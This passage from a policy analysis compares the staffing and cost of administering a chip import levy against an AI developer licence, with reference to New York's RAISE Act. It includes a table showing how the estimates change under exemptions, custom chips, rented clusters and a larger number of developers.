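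### Why cost per dollar collected is no guide to a licence

The levy costs the government between 1.6 and 6.3 cents for every $100 it collects. This ratio is useful for judging a tax meant to raise money, but less useful if the government mainly wants to slow AI. When companies respond to the levy by buying fewer chips, revenue falls but the cost of the fixed staff doesn't, so the cost per $100 collected rises even though the policy is working.

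A licence has no comparable measure of success. New York's legislature wrote that reporting lets the government monitor dangerous capabilities if they emerge, according to the text published by the State Senate. The state charges developers for administering the law, so it aims to collect about one dollar for each dollar it spends. That ratio would stay the same if the office doubled its staff or failed to notice a dangerous model.

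Absolute cost is a fairer comparison. The highest estimate for the levy, $12.5 million, is below the lowest for a licence, $14.7 million, although reporting could cost less than either. The difference per filer is much larger because the levy has more than twelve times as many filers. The high estimate per developer, $8.7 million, is less than 1 percent of the duty on this one cluster. A large developer could pay that through fees, but a company just above the compute threshold would find it much harder.

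### Changing one assumption at a time

| Change | Levy staff | Licence staff | New records officials need |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13–50 | 49–208 | None |
| Half the chips go to exempt data centers | 21–85 | 49–208 | For the levy, sites, power load and installed chips |
| The owner designs its own chips | 18–70 | 49–208 | For the levy, suppliers' prices and costs; for a licence, suppliers' chip counts |
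| Developers rent their chips | 13–50 | 51–218 | For a licence, cloud contracts and bills |
| Ten times as many developers | 13–50 | 355–892 | For a licence, the owners of smaller clusters |

Exempting some data centers changes the cost of administering the levy most. If the exemption covers half the chips, at 50 sites, officials spend 180 to 900 extra hours a year on each site and one to four hours on each of 4,500 exempt shipments. The annual cost rises to between $5.1 million and $21.3 million, which overlaps with the range for a licence. Revenue falls to $10 billion, so the cost per $100 of revenue roughly triples, to between 5 and 21 cents.

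Officials would now need data center records to administer the levy. The company in the example would owe nothing if it could show that its site qualified, and $1 billion if it could not. It would have to supply utility contracts and evidence that the chips had reached the building. If the exemption also required the chips to stay there, officials would need serial numbers and repeat visits. Moving a tenth of the chips to a taxable site would put $100 million of duty at stake. The White House said the January duty should apply to imports that don't contribute to building up the American technology supply chain. That test would be harder to administer because it is vaguer, and an inspector would find such a contribution harder to measure than megawatts.

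If the company designed its own chips and paid suppliers $12,000 for each, the duty could fall from $1 billion to $300 million. US customs law generally adds the cost of design work to the declared value only if the work was done abroad, so design work in California would not count. The table includes 5 to 20 extra people to value such chips. A charge of 62.5 cents per unit of TPP would bring the duty back to $10,000 per chip without requiring those extra people or data center records. An excise due at first use would require data center records, because officials would have to know when the owner switched the chips on.

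Custom chips also make a licence harder to check because there is no outside seller to ask. The licensing office would need the same suppliers' records as a tax auditor, or would have to count the chips in the data center.

Renting the cluster makes almost no difference to the levy, since the cloud company or its supplier pays the duty. It does give a licensing office an outside record of the run, because the cloud bill for 90 days would show 216 million chip-hours, far more than a run of 10^26 operations needs. If the office spent between 180 and 900 hours checking the records of each of 20 cloud companies, it would need between two and ten more people. If the rented cluster were in Malaysia, the United States would collect no duty on it, but New York's rules could still apply to the model once the developer offered it in New York.

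With ten times as many developers, there would be 80 companies and 240 applications. Licensing would cost a total of between $113 million and $316 million a year, even if the number of inspected data centers stayed at 50. The cost per developer would fall to between $1.4 million and $3.9 million, because more companies would share the fixed costs and the inspectors. Reporting would need between 35 and 160 people, while the levy's staff would not change.

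A lower threshold could cause such an increase. A cluster of 10,000 of these chips would pass 10^25 operations in 29 days, so with that threshold the office would have to know who controlled clusters a tenth the size of the one in the example. Customs entries could give it only an incomplete starting list, so it would need its own chip records to find a developer that had not applied.

New York may soon need chip records for another reason. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version of the law that would require state-licensed independent audits and could limit AI companies' computing resources. To enforce such a limit, DIGIT would need more than a list of owners and contacts; it would need a count of the accelerators each developer owned or rented, including those in other states. It would have to update that count whenever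 a company bought more chips or signed a new cloud contract.
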